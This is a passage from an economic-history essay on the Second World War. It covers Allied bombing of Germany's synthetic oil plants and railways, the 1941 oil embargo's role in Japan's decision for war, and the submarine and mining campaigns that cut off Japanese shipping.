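$$n\,\mathrm{CO}+2n\,\mathrm{H_2}\rightarrow(\mathrm{CH_2})_n+n\,\mathrm{H_2O}$$

The second reaction, Fischer-Tropsch, needs only about 200°C and at most 20 times atmospheric pressure. It yields good diesel oil, wax and poor petrol, but no aviation fuel. Germany wanted fuel for its air force, so it mostly built hydrogenation plants. When war broke out, the hydrogenation plants could make 1,227,000 tons a year, compared with 240,000 tons from Fischer-Tropsch. *German Oil Production*, a record of the post-war questioning of a Leuna manager, confirms that hydrogenation supplied the overwhelming share of aviation fuel.

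### A substitute that Germany could not replace

Synthetic fuel cost several times as much as imported oil, but Germany wanted protection against another blockade. To get companies to make the fuel, the government taxed imports heavily and in 1934 guaranteed IG Farben's prices and sales for ten years. In 1936 it planned ten more hydrogenation plants at a cost of 1,150 million marks. The plants that bombers later attacked were therefore already a substitute for imported oil, which Germany could not count on.

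Germany had also used up most of the easy ways to save fuel. Civilians used about 200,000 tons of petrol a month at the start of the war and less than 24,000 in 1944. About 86,000 vehicles ran on gas from onboard burners fuelled with wood, peat or coal, and the army fitted them to at least fifty Tiger tanks. Ball bearings still had many unimportant uses in 1943, but by 1944 most of the remaining petrol went to the armed forces.

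Romania and Hungary provided about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943. Nearly all its aviation fuel came from 16 synthetic plants, three of which started up only in 1944. These plants were too large and complicated to disperse the way aircraft firms had dispersed their factories. In April 1944 Germany had 1,372,000 tons of petrol, aviation fuel and diesel in stock, which Krammer puts at about three months' supply.

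### The oil campaign

American bombers attacked the synthetic oil plants on 12 May 1944 and again on 28 May. The main attack came after the Normandy landings in June, because supporting the landings took priority. By July the Allies had hit every major plant.

Monthly output from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons in April to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a drop of 95%. Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* gives these figures as Germany's total output of oil products, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey shows that they cover only the synthetic plants. The plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, a drop of 97%.

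The cut in oil supply was deep and fast, the kind that is hardest to offset with substitutes. The Allies achieved it even though their bombing was inaccurate. In a year they made 651 attacks on oil targets and dropped 208,566 tons of bombs, only about 15% of which hit the target.

Bombing had cut the output of Germany's synthetic fuel plants by two-thirds by June 1944. These plants stood inside Germany and used German coal, so their losses cannot be explained by the revisionist argument that Allied armies ended Germany's fuel supply by capturing its sources, which Parramore describes in *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry*. The argument is partly true of Romania, which Soviet troops occupied in August 1944, although bombing and mines in the Danube had already reduced its deliveries.

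### Repair and renewed attack at Leuna

On 30 May the government gave Edmund Geilenberg, who had run munitions production, almost unlimited power to take workers and materials from other industries. He used up to 350,000 people to repair the plants, disperse them where possible and build new ones underground. The war ended before the underground plants were finished. Repairs went much faster than the underground construction, and the Allies had to keep bombing the repaired plants.

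Leuna was the largest synthetic oil plant and one of the best defended, with smoke screens, decoy plants and more than 500 anti-aircraft guns. The Allies attacked it 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, but only about a tenth fell inside the plant. The table shows some of the raids, with figures from *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which appears to reprint a report by the American survey's oil experts.

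| Raid | Tons dropped | Tons exploding in the plant | Output before the raid | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 490 | 95 | 96% | restart in 10 days |
| 28 May | 133 | 41 | 8% | 70% in 22 days |
| 7 July | 93 | 31 | 76% | 80% in 14 days |
| 20 July | 361 | 87 | 53% | 70% in 14 days |
| 28–29 July | 2,945 | 291 | 35% | 80% in 150 days |
| 24 August | 450 | 75 | 0% | 70% in 180 days |
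| 14 January 1945 | 2,413 | 260 | 15% | 70% in 270 days |

Even small raids stopped production, mainly by cutting pipes and cables. The Leuna plant had 65 gas generators working in parallel and could keep running without several of them. But every part of the plant needed steam, water and electricity, and the first raid made over 250 major breaks in the lines that carried them. Repairing these breaks took few materials but a lot of labour. Later raids also damaged boilers, pumps and compressors, so estimated repair times grew from weeks to months.

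A simple model shows why the timing of raids mattered so much. Suppose each raid stops a plant completely, and output then recovers evenly over R weeks. If raids come every T weeks, average output is:

$$\text{average output}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{T}{2R} & \text{if } T\le R\\[2ex]1-\dfrac{R}{2T} & \text{if } T\ge R\end{cases}$$

If each raid stops a plant's output and recovery takes six weeks at a steady rate, a raid every three weeks holds average output to 25%, because output reaches only 50% before the next raid. With a raid every 12 weeks, output averages 50% during the six weeks of repair and 100% for the next six, or 75% overall, even though each raid does the same damage.

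Faster repairs also raise a plant's average output. If Geilenberg's workers could cut the recovery time from six weeks to three, a plant bombed every three weeks would average 50% of its full output instead of 25%.

According to the Air University History Office, the Allies tracked repairs in aerial photographs and attacked again when a plant was close to full production. In the model, a plant averages 50% of full output if the attacker waits for full recovery. The Allies did better than that at Leuna, where in July they struck when output had reached 76%, then 53%, then 35%.

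Leuna averaged about 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The 22 attacks came about once every two weeks. At that rate, the model gives an average of 9% if a full recovery takes about 12 weeks, which matches the 84 days estimated after the raid of 28 May. The match is partly luck, because the raids were unevenly spaced and several missed almost completely.

The Allies bombed the oil plant at Leuna repeatedly, which contradicts Harrison's statement that repeated bombing could have stopped the Germans from rebuilding their oil plants but "was not undertaken". The criticism is fairer for earlier attacks on oil, such as the August 1943 raid on the Romanian refineries at Ploesti, which the Allies did not follow up until the next April.

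### What the loss of fuel did

From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. The air force suffered first. It shortened pilot training, and factories cut the final running-in of aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. Experienced pilots had to fly more often to protect the beginners, so more of them died. Krammer says the air force eventually operated on a tenth of the fuel it needed. The fuel plants became easier to bomb because there were fewer capable pilots to defend them.

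In October Speer saw a column of 150 army trucks, each pulled by four oxen. In December the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, hoping to capture Allied stocks. It failed to capture them and lost many armoured units when their tanks ran dry. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet army at the Baranov bridgehead in Poland, but the tanks had no petrol, and Soviet forces overran them.

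The raids also reduced the output of products that the Allies had not made a priority. Many synthetic fuel plants made nitrogen compounds, and monthly output of nitrogen fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. As in the First World War, farms lost their share first. They had received 54% of the nitrogen for the 1943–44 crop year, and the government eventually cut their allocation for the next year to nothing. When that no longer freed enough nitrogen, munitions makers mixed rock salt into the explosive in their shells.

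The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it got its hydrogen from Leuna, and by the end of 1944 rubber output was about a sixth of its wartime peak. Bloch had expected damage to spread like this, but it spread through a few closely connected chemical plants rather than the whole economy. The American survey found no sign that the rubber shortage limited war production or the army's movements before the war ended.

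### The railway campaign

Germany entered the war with more railway lines and yards than it needed, and bombing did not seriously reduce traffic until September 1944. The Allies then began hitting yards, bridges, lines and moving trains across western Germany. The railways loaded about 900,000 wagons in the week ending 19 August, 700,000 in the last week of October and 550,000 in the week ending 23 December. In the first week of March 1945 they loaded 214,000.

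Other transport could not replace the railways. Lorries carried less than 3% of Germany's freight. Rivers and canals had carried more than a fifth, but on 23 September bombers cut the canals that linked the Ruhr to the north coast and central Germany. Three weeks later a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne and blocked the Rhine.

Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic, and most of German industry ran on it. The Essen railway division, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal traffic, supplied 21,400 coal wagons a day at the start of 1944, about 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 by January 1945. The railways began seizing coal from the trains to fuel their own locomotives, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. Some locomotives in southern Germany stood idle for lack of coal.

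The British survey unit looked for evidence that bombing had caused the fall in traffic. It compared monthly wagon loadings in Germany's 31 railway districts during 1944. Loadings fell sharply from August, but only in the 23 districts that the Allies had attacked. The unit then compared national loadings with arms output from June 1944 to March 1945, and found that arms output fell one or two months after loadings did.

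### Why other resources could not fill the gap

Sharing out spare ball bearings and assembling aircraft from parts made in dispersed plants both needed working transport. Stocks, substitutes and spare machines are little use in the wrong place, so an attack on transport weakens most other forms of adaptation at once. Harrison compares the result with the collapse of Japan's war economy after it lost its shipping.

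To have this effect, an attacker has to cut many routes and keep them cut, as the Allies could by late 1944, because trains can go around a single broken bridge. German factories could then only use up the stocks they already held. Some firms still had ample steel at the end of the war, although steel output in the Ruhr had fallen by 80% in the second half of 1944.

Stockpiles and official priorities still delayed the effect on weapons. Germany made more tanks and other armoured vehicles in December 1944 than in any other month of the war, three months after the heavy rail attacks began. The American survey found that total output held up fairly well until November, then fell sharply in nearly every industry.

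Jurgen Brauer and Hubert van Tuyll, whose study Harrison discusses, argue that the rail attacks hurt the army by delaying troops and weapons but did not reduce Germany's potential to produce arms. The delays did matter, but Harrison points to ample evidence that industry in the Ruhr was paralysed. Factories that could not get coal or send out finished goods lost production even if their machines still worked.

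### Which campaign mattered more?

The American survey concluded that the Allies should have attacked oil sooner and more often. The British unit thought the railway attacks did more to cause the final collapse of fuel supplies, because they cut off deliveries between industries and stopped Germany from distributing its remaining stocks. Solly Zuckerman, the British report's lead author, had been responsible for the wartime plan to bomb railways in occupied France, so he had a stake in the answer.

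The Americans, too, called the attack on transport the "decisive blow" to the German economy as a whole. The two surveys disagreed mainly about fuel.

Krammer agrees with the British view of fuel. He cites post-war estimates that bombing destroyed only 13% of Germany's capacity to produce it, and concludes that the breakdown of transport did the real damage. But a plant with broken steam pipes can keep nearly all its capacity and still produce nothing. Leuna averaged only 9% of normal output, even though it could have returned to 70% within months without replacing any essential equipment.

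The dates also support the American view on fuel production. Synthetic output fell to 17,000 tons in September, when the heavy rail attacks were only beginning. The British explanation fits the following winter better, when the available fuel often could not reach the front. Oil attacks probably caused most of the fuel shortage in 1944, while rail attacks probably did more to stop the rest of the economy.

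The evidence that the rail campaign reduced arms output is weaker than the evidence that it reduced traffic. The British comparison covers just ten months. Germany was also losing territory, fuel and steel in those months, and the Allies were bombing its cities more heavily than ever, so almost any two measures of the German economy would have fallen together. The British unit allowed for lost territory and found that this loss had little direct effect on arms output before 1945. The comparison between districts is better evidence because it includes places that the Allies did not bomb, though the attacked districts may also have been closer to the fighting.

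### Winning control of the air first

Neither the oil campaign nor the rail campaign could have worked in 1943. Bombers usually needed daylight to hit a fuel plant and repeated raids to close it, and the rail campaign had to reach yards and bridges all over western Germany. The Allies could do neither until their long-range escorts had worn down the German fighter force. Harrison therefore thinks attacks on an economy work alongside combat but cannot replace it.

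According to the American survey, the bomber force was already large enough to attack oil several months before May. Starting in March might have emptied Germany's fuel stocks by early autumn, but it would have taken bombers away from preparations for the invasion.

The Allies never made electricity a main target, partly because they believed the German grid could replace losses in one area with power from another. The survey found that this was wrong, and that German officials had feared an attack on the power supply. Germany was already short of power, and 45 large stations provided almost 40% of its generating capacity. This seems to be the opposite of the planners' mistake with ball bearings, which Germany replaced better than they had expected.

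## Did the 1941 oil embargo cause Japan to attack?

Unlike Germany, which lost its fuel plants in the middle of a war, Japan lost most of its oil imports while it was still at peace with its suppliers. In July and August 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) stopped trading with Japan, which according to EBSCO cut off nearly 90% of its imported oil. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and invaded oil-rich southeast Asia.

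Japan had few ways to adapt. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and the war was using up its reserves. In *Japan's Decision for War*, the American army historian Louis Morton writes that neither cuts in civilian use nor synthetic fuel ever ended Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers.

### The countdown

Within days of the American measures, Japanese officials were calculating how long Japan could last. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the Planning Board that coordinated the war economy, expected collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for 18 months of war.

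Suzuki gave ministers and military chiefs a more detailed forecast on 30 October. It survives in a post-war history written from the Japanese side, ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*. He assumed that war would begin in early December and that Japan would capture the southern oil fields within four or five months. The third column below is calculated from his other figures and excludes oil use met by Japan's own production.

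| Million tons | Oil from captured fields | Oil used | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | | | 8.40 |
| First year | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second year | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third year | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

In the first year of war Japan would use about 560,000 tons of oil a month. At that rate, and without oil from the captured fields, its stock would last 15 months, three months less than Nagano had estimated.

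Suzuki also warned that if Japan waited until March to start the war, it would run out of oil halfway through the second year. We can use this to estimate Japan's prewar consumption. The war would reduce the stock by 5.85 million tons in the first year and another 1.2 million in half of the second, so Japan would have to start with about 7.05 million tons. That is 1.35 million less than in December, or about 340,000 tons a month over four months. At that rate, the December stock of 8.4 million tons would last 25 months, which fits Suzuki's two years.

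The plan had almost no margin. It forecast that oil stocks would fall as low as 150,000 tons, which Japan would use in about 11 days of war. No forecast of oil production in a war zone could be that accurate, and one in which stocks never quite ran out was convenient for anyone who wanted to fight. But leaders who believed the figures had reason to think they must attack almost at once or not at all.

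### From export licences to a full embargo

The United States had increased the pressure in stages. According to Defense Media Network, it ended its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt restrict exports of goods needed for national defence, and he banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some kinds of steel and scrap iron. The list of banned goods grew over the next year, but he left out crude oil, hoping the threat of a complete embargo would restrain Japan.

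Japan's talks to get more oil from the Dutch East Indies failed on 17 June 1941, according to Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). In late July Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. One purpose was to threaten the Dutch into selling oil, so Japan provoked the embargo partly by trying to protect itself against a shortage.

On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy. Japan could no longer spend its dollars without American permission. The freeze also disrupted Japan's trade with Latin America and Europe, because Japanese firms settled payments for that trade in the United States.

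Even then, Roosevelt had not formally banned all oil. According to a press report, Papers Past's *Embargo on Oil*, his order of 1 August stopped exports of motor and aviation fuel and the materials for making them, but allowed other petroleum products in pre-war quantities. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* argues that he meant to keep oil flowing through licences, which he could have increased or reduced depending on Japan's behaviour.

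Buyers needed permission both to export the oil and to pay for it. A committee of three officials controlled these licences, and Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated it. If the committee refused to release the dollars, an export licence was useless. Acheson wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and claimed that it would not provoke war. In August 1941, Roosevelt was meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull was on holiday. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) concludes that Acheson turned an ambiguous measure into an almost total embargo.

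Other officials helped Acheson. According to Vandenbroeck, whose website is not a strong source, American officials had drafted the freeze in March because they expected it to hurt Japan more than bans on particular goods. In August the Japanese trading company Mitsui offered to barter $60 million of silk for American goods, mainly oil, a trade that would have needed no dollars. Acheson and Vice President Henry Wallace refused the offer on 15 September, about a month after Roosevelt's return. World News Research reports that Roosevelt had cited a shortage on the East Coast as a reason to halt oil sales to Japan. Officials may have made the embargo stricter than Roosevelt first intended, but he had time to loosen it before December and did not.

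### Waiting or striking

Japan's leaders could wait, make concessions or attack. Waiting became less attractive every month. Suppose the best alternative to war is worth A, a successful war is worth W and defeat is worth L. If p is the chance of success, war looks better when:

$$p>\frac{A-L}{W-L}$$

Suppose a government values success in war at 100 and defeat at 0, using invented numbers. If oil keeps arriving, carrying on as before might be worth 60, so the government would prefer war only if its chance of success were above 60%. If an embargo lowers the value of carrying on to 20, a 21% chance is enough. The embargo hasn't improved the chance of success, but it can make a government prefer a war it would probably lose to certain decline.

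Delay would also have reduced the chance of success. Nagano put the two navies' total strength at 7.5 for Japan and 10 for the United States. Only 60% of the American strength was in the Pacific, which gave Japan a local advantage of 7.5 to 6, but the Americans were building ships and reinforcing the Philippines. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) counts 1,290 Allied land-based aircraft in the region, most of them obsolete. Japanese leaders thought that the United States could not counter-attack for 18 months to two years, and that it would then compromise rather than take heavy losses. None of them expected to conquer the United States.

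Japan's army and navy chiefs had reasons for haste besides oil. On 24 September they demanded a decision by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked Manchuria, and the weather also favoured an early start.

The third option, concession, could still have been better than waiting or fighting. In the example, a government that valued a settlement at 50 would fight only if its chance of success was above 50%, however little oil it had. Nagano at first advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the United States. When Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye met his senior ministers on 12 October, the foreign minister still saw room for agreement, according to JACAR, a Japanese archive of official documents. Two days later Konoye urged the war minister, Hideki Tojo, to "give in for a time" over keeping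 troops in China. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo became prime minister.

By 5 November Suzuki was telling the Imperial Conference, where leaders confirmed major decisions before the Emperor, that Japan would eventually have to yield if it did not go to war. Tojo agreed that submission was inevitable if nothing changed. At the final conference on 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, head of the Emperor's advisory council, was sure Japan would win early victories but warned that it could not store enough materials for a long war. He consented to war because he saw no alternative. The leaders knew they were gambling, much as the German navy had in 1917 when it bet on starving Britain before America could intervene effectively.

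### Embargo, empire or American terms?

The strongest evidence that the embargo caused the attack is how quickly Japanese planning changed. In March 1941 the navy had only an extremely rough study of a full-scale war against the United States and Britain. By mid-August, less than three weeks after the freeze, the army and navy had agreed on a strategy for fighting the Americans, British and Dutch together. According to the history on ibiblio, the embargo virtually forced Japan to study such a war. A Japanese account might be expected to stress outside pressure, but this one also blames the military chiefs for insisting on a deadline.

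Others see the embargo as a late step in an expansion that Japan had already chosen. Japan's official programme of 1936 included controlling China and moving into southeast Asia for raw materials. In December 1940 the army told three divisions to train for the tropics, and by January 1941 pilots were photographing Malaya and the Philippines while officials printed money for the territories Japan hoped to occupy. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto also began planning the Pearl Harbor raid in January. ibiblio's *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* dates some naval war preparations to 10 April. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, the Imperial Conference decided to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America.

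These preparations show that Japan was willing to risk war, but not that it had decided to fight the United States in 1941. The army still hoped to delay American entry by going around the Philippines. After the 2 July decision, the American reaction to the move into Indochina completely surprised the Japanese government.

The third explanation is that the United States offered no terms that Japan's leaders could accept. In November Japan offered to move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. In return it wanted American oil, normal trade, help in getting materials from the Dutch East Indies and an end to American interference in its dealings with China. Hull thought accepting this would be "virtually a surrender". American officials drafted a temporary agreement, which Stark supported because it would give the navy time to prepare. But China protested bitterly, and Churchill backed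 its objections. On 26 November Hull instead sent a note calling for Japan to leave China altogether.

Japanese leaders treated the note as an ultimatum, yet they were about to go to war without having settled what the Americans were asking for. When Hara asked on 1 December whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had occupied since 1931, the foreign minister replied that he was not sure but believed it did. The government could also still have called off the attack, because the fleet that had sailed for Hawaii on 26 November planned to suspend operations if the talks succeeded.

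The war in China explains why Japan would not accept American terms, the southern programme explains where it would go for oil, and the embargo best explains why it attacked in December 1941. Without the embargo, Japan might still have attacked later, but its leaders would have had much less reason to hurry.

### A threat carried out too soon

A threat deters only while whoever makes it can still choose not to carry it out. Roosevelt had held off cutting Japan's supply of crude oil so that he could use the cutoff as a threat. Once the oil stopped, Japan no longer risked losing it by invading the Dutch East Indies, and invading became a way to replace it.

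The two countries had hardly any time to bargain beforehand. On 24 July Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if all sides treated the territory as neutral. He froze Japan's assets two days later, when its troops were already moving. Afterwards the United States could still have used the embargo to coerce Japan by offering to lift it, but the concessions it wanted in return had become very large. In November Japan offered to partly reverse the move that had triggered the freeze, but this was not enough to restore the oil.

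The Japanese leaders' surprise suggests that they had not expected a full embargo in response to occupying southern Indochina. A longer warning might therefore have had some effect, even though Japan had ignored two years of growing restrictions. In a 2009 paper summarised in Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, Jeffrey Record of the US Air War College notes that deterrence depends on what the target believes. American observers quoted in Papers Past's *No Oil for Japan* read the embargo as a warning that the United States was ready for a showdown, but Japanese planners knew that its forces in the Pacific were not ready.

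### Fear of blockade as a reason for conquest

Harrison argues that Germany and Japan had sought land partly because they feared losing their imports. The historian Nicholas Mulder similarly argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the threat of sanctions between the wars encouraged these governments to seek self-sufficiency and then territory.

Conquest could make a country more vulnerable to blockade. By 1940 Germany controlled parts of western Europe where 25 million people lived on imported food, and the British blockade now covered them too. Germany responded in part by invading the Soviet Union to take Ukraine's grain, under a plan to starve 30 million Soviet people. Japan's war in China used up the oil that its leaders were afraid of losing. Fear of blockade gave both governments a reason to expand sooner, though it was not their only motive. Hitler also wanted a racial empire,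 and Japan's army wanted to dominate Asia.

Harrison also cites two statistical studies which found that trade sanctions made armed conflict between states more likely. That does not prove that sanctions cause wars, because governments impose them in disputes that are already serious.

### Could a partial embargo have done better?

A partial embargo would at least have slowed the countdown. If Japan had a stock S, used u a month and could still import q, its oil would have lasted:

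$$T=\frac{S}{u-q}\ \text{months}$$

Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil in stock and used 340,000 tons a month, so under a complete embargo the stock would last about 25 months. If Japan had still been able to import 170,000 tons a month, the stock would have lasted about four years. But Japan would then have kept fighting in China with American oil, and could have saved some of that oil for a larger war.

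The delay would have been worthwhile only under several conditions. Roosevelt would have needed control of the licences, and Tokyo would have had to believe that it would get more oil if it held back and none if it advanced further. The United States would also have had to accept a limited concession, such as withdrawal from Indochina, and leave China for later. Tojo's refusal in October makes it doubtful that the army would have given up more. Finally, the Americans would have had to use the time to strengthen their forces, since Harrison thinks economic threats could have deterred Japan only alongside military ones.

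Delay would probably have favoured the United States. Japan's decision rested partly on the belief that Germany had neutralised the Soviet Union and left Britain helpless. On 7 December, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the German armed forces announced that they had halted operations on the eastern front. If Japan's leaders had felt able to wait until spring, they would have had to decide without expecting a quick German victory.

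## How did submarines and mines cut off Japan?

Japan captured the oil fields of southeast Asia in early 1942, but it had to ship the oil home, a voyage of nearly ten days from Singapore. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947), Japan also imported all its rubber, cotton and bauxite (the ore used to make aluminium), and over half of its iron ore and coking coal. Imports provided about a fifth of its calories. Ships also carried much of the trade within Japan. The main coal mines were on islands at either end of the country, most factories were in the middle, and only two main railway lines ran the length of Honshu, the largest island.

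Japan had about 6 million tons of merchant shipping, of which its army and navy had taken nearly 4.1 million tons for their own use. Planners expected to get many of these ships back after the first conquests. The army did release about 721,000 tons in 1942, but heavy fighting in the Solomon Islands from August stopped most of the planned returns. The army, the navy and civilian officials ran three separate fleets throughout the war, so empty ships passed each other in opposite directions despite a severe shortage.

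### A slow start

Just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. The United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 partly over the same practice. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States had only 51 submarines in the Pacific when Stark gave the order, 39 of them modern. Only about a third of the force could be on patrol at any time.

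American submarines' torpedoes often failed. On one patrol in 1942, the submarine *Drum* fired 23 torpedoes and nine failed to hit. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains' aim. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who later ran the Pacific submarine campaign, had a submarine fire into a fishing net off Australia and found that the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep on average. Other faults took much longer to fix, and torpedoes remained unreliable for much of the first two years of the war. Many captains who had trained in peacetime were also too cautious.

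Japan's merchant fleet nevertheless began to shrink in April 1942, mainly because Japan was building so few new cargo ships. The navy had first claim on the shipyards and little interest in building them.

### Codebreaking and convoys

In early 1943 American analysts broke the code that Japan used to route its merchant ships. Each convoy reported its position at noon every day, so a submarine captain could learn where it was heading and wait there. Submarines sank about 1.36 million tons of merchant shipping that year. Japan lost 1.8 million tons in all and built 769,000, which replaced 43% of its losses.

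Convoys had saved Britain in 1917 partly because they were hard to find, but Japanese convoys revealed their positions by radio. They were also poorly defended. Until about March 1944 Japan regularly used only some 25 vessels as escorts. These had almost no equipment for detecting submarines, and many were worn-out ships that the fleet no longer wanted. Some merchant ships carried wooden dummy guns. Japan had more than 150 escorts by the end of 1944, but by then it had lost much of the merchant fleet they were supposed to protect.

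Convoys also reduced the cargo each ship could deliver. Ships waited in port for a convoy to assemble, sailed at the speed of the slowest ship, and followed the coast to stay in shallow water. By late 1944 the voyage between Japan and Singapore could take 24 days. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that convoys and detours cut the freight moved per ship by 43% in the last months of the war. At that rate, a fleet half its original size would carry less than 30% of its original cargo.

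Ships that avoided one weapon often exposed themselves to another. Ships that stayed near the Chinese coast to escape submarines came within reach of American aircraft based in China, and shallow coastal water was also the best place to lay mines. Ships that sheltered in harbour were easy targets for carrier aircraft, which sank 186,000 tons of shipping in two days at Truk, a Japanese base in the central Pacific, in February 1944.

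From September 1943 to the end of 1944, submarines alone sank over 3 million tons of Japanese shipping. The worst losses came between September and November 1944, around the American landings in the Philippines, when Japan lost more than a third of its remaining fleet. In January 1945 American carriers entered the South China Sea and sank another 280,000 tons there and off Formosa (now Taiwan). Japan stopped sending convoys to Singapore in March.

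### Tankers as targets

Japan lost few tankers in the first two years of the war, partly because they were fast. It started the war with 575,000 tons of tankers and added 275,000 tons by the end of 1943. American submarines had orders to attack warships first, and their commanders did not specifically tell them to hunt tankers until 1944. Tanker losses did not consistently exceed new construction until August of that year.

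Japan's oil imports began to fall in August 1943, partly because convoys slowed the tankers, and stopped completely in April 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey believed that if submarines had concentrated on tanker routes from mid-1942, Japan might have faced an acute fuel shortage by the end of 1943, a year earlier than it did. That date looks optimistic because the submarines' torpedoes were unreliable at the time. But the failure to concentrate on tankers probably prolonged the war, since a tanker was much harder to do without than an ordinary cargo ship.

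### Who sank the ships?

Japan had 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping during the war, including new and captured vessels, and lost 8.9 million. The table gives the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's percentages and the tonnages calculated from them. Its losses include ships so badly damaged that they were still out of action at the end of the war.

| Cause of loss | Share | Million tons |
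|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 54.7% | 4.9 |
| Carrier aircraft | 16.3% | 1.5 |
| Land-based aircraft | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Mines | 9.3% | 0.8 |
| Accidents and gunfire from surface ships | about 5% | 0.5 |

After the war, a joint army and navy committee compared American and Japanese records. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it found that American submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships totalling 4,779,902 tons, within about 2% of the Survey's tonnage. Higher totals of around 1,150 ships include those sunk by other Allied submarines. The United States lost 52 submarines and 3,505 men, more than a fifth of the Americans who served at sea in submarines.

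### Operation Starvation

By early 1945 most of Japan's remaining ships were bringing food, coal and ore from Korea and northern China, across waters that American submarines found hard to enter. The navy wanted B-29 bombers to mine these routes from the air. Sallagar (1974), in *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")*, writes that air force commanders resisted because they wanted the aircraft for bombing. They agreed largely because they feared the navy would otherwise gain a claim to its own long-range bombers.

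The mines lay on the seabed and were set off by a passing ship's magnetism, noise or effect on water pressure. Technicians on the island of Tinian could set a mine to stay inactive for a time, or to let several ships pass before it exploded. A minesweeper might therefore cross a channel safely without clearing it. The bombers flew singly at night, at 5,000 to 6,000 feet, and dropped the mines by parachute.

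Their first target was the Shimonoseki Strait, between Honshu and Kyushu, which connects Japan's Inland Sea with the routes to Korea and China. After two large missions on 27 and 30 March, traffic through the strait fell to an estimated 25% of normal. In April, a naval force sent to help defend Okinawa had to leave the Inland Sea by another exit, which American forces were watching, and carrier aircraft sank the battleship *Yamato*.

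| Dates in 1945 | Main purpose | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Mines laid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 2 May | Close Shimonoseki and support the Okinawa invasion | 246 | 5 | 2,030 |
| 3 to 12 May | Blockade the industrial ports | 195 | 0 | 1,422 |
| 13 May to 6 June | Blockade north-west Honshu and Kyushu | 209 | 3 | 1,313 |
| 7 June to 8 July | Tighten that blockade | 404 | 1 | 3,542 |
| 9 July to 15 August | Complete the blockade, including Korean ports | 474 | 6 | 3,746 |
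| Total | | 1,528 | 15 | 12,053 |

The planners soon found that mining a port lightly every few days kept it closed longer than one heavy attack did, because clearing a few mines from a channel took almost as long as clearing many. Repeated attacks had kept German fuel plants closed in much the same way.

Japan used more than 20,000 men to counter the mines. Lookouts, radar operators and aircrews watched where the mines fell, and engineers took apart those that landed on dry ground. Eventually the Japanese could sweep every American type except the pressure mine and one acoustic mine. Captain Kyuzo Tamura, a Japanese mine officer, told American interrogators that the attackers had made his job easier by laying mines in simple rows. From mid-May they also came every second night, so his lookouts knew when to expect them. But a new type of mine could take one or two months to defeat, and the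 whole campaign lasted less than five months.

Sallagar estimates that the mines sank or severely damaged 700,000 to 1.25 million tons of shipping. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, using a stricter measure, gives about 670,000 tons sunk or disabled for the rest of the war. Mines also delayed ships they never hit, and cut off 19 of Japan's 22 main merchant shipyards, so owners could not get damaged vessels repaired.

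In August 1945 steel ships carried only 7.8% as much cargo as in October 1942. Mines were only partly responsible, because submarines and aircraft had already destroyed most of the fleet, and by May the ships still in service had only 10% to 20% of their former fuel supply. Still, the mining achieved a great deal for the loss of 15 bombers, and the air force could have started it months earlier if it had wanted to.

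### Why war production kept rising until late 1944

Japan's imports of 16 bulk goods, including coal, iron ore, bauxite and grain, fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944. But national product, in constant prices, rose from 41 billion yen in the fiscal year 1942 to 50 billion in 1944. The share going to war rose from 31% to 52%, so war spending roughly doubled, from about 13 billion yen to 26 billion.

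As Japan lost merchant ships, officials kept up ship and aircraft production mainly by diverting steel from civilian goods, trucks and tanks. Monthly aircraft output peaked at 2,572 in September 1944, more than two years after the merchant fleet had begun to shrink. Stockpiles, and the time metal took to pass through the factories, also delayed the fall in output.

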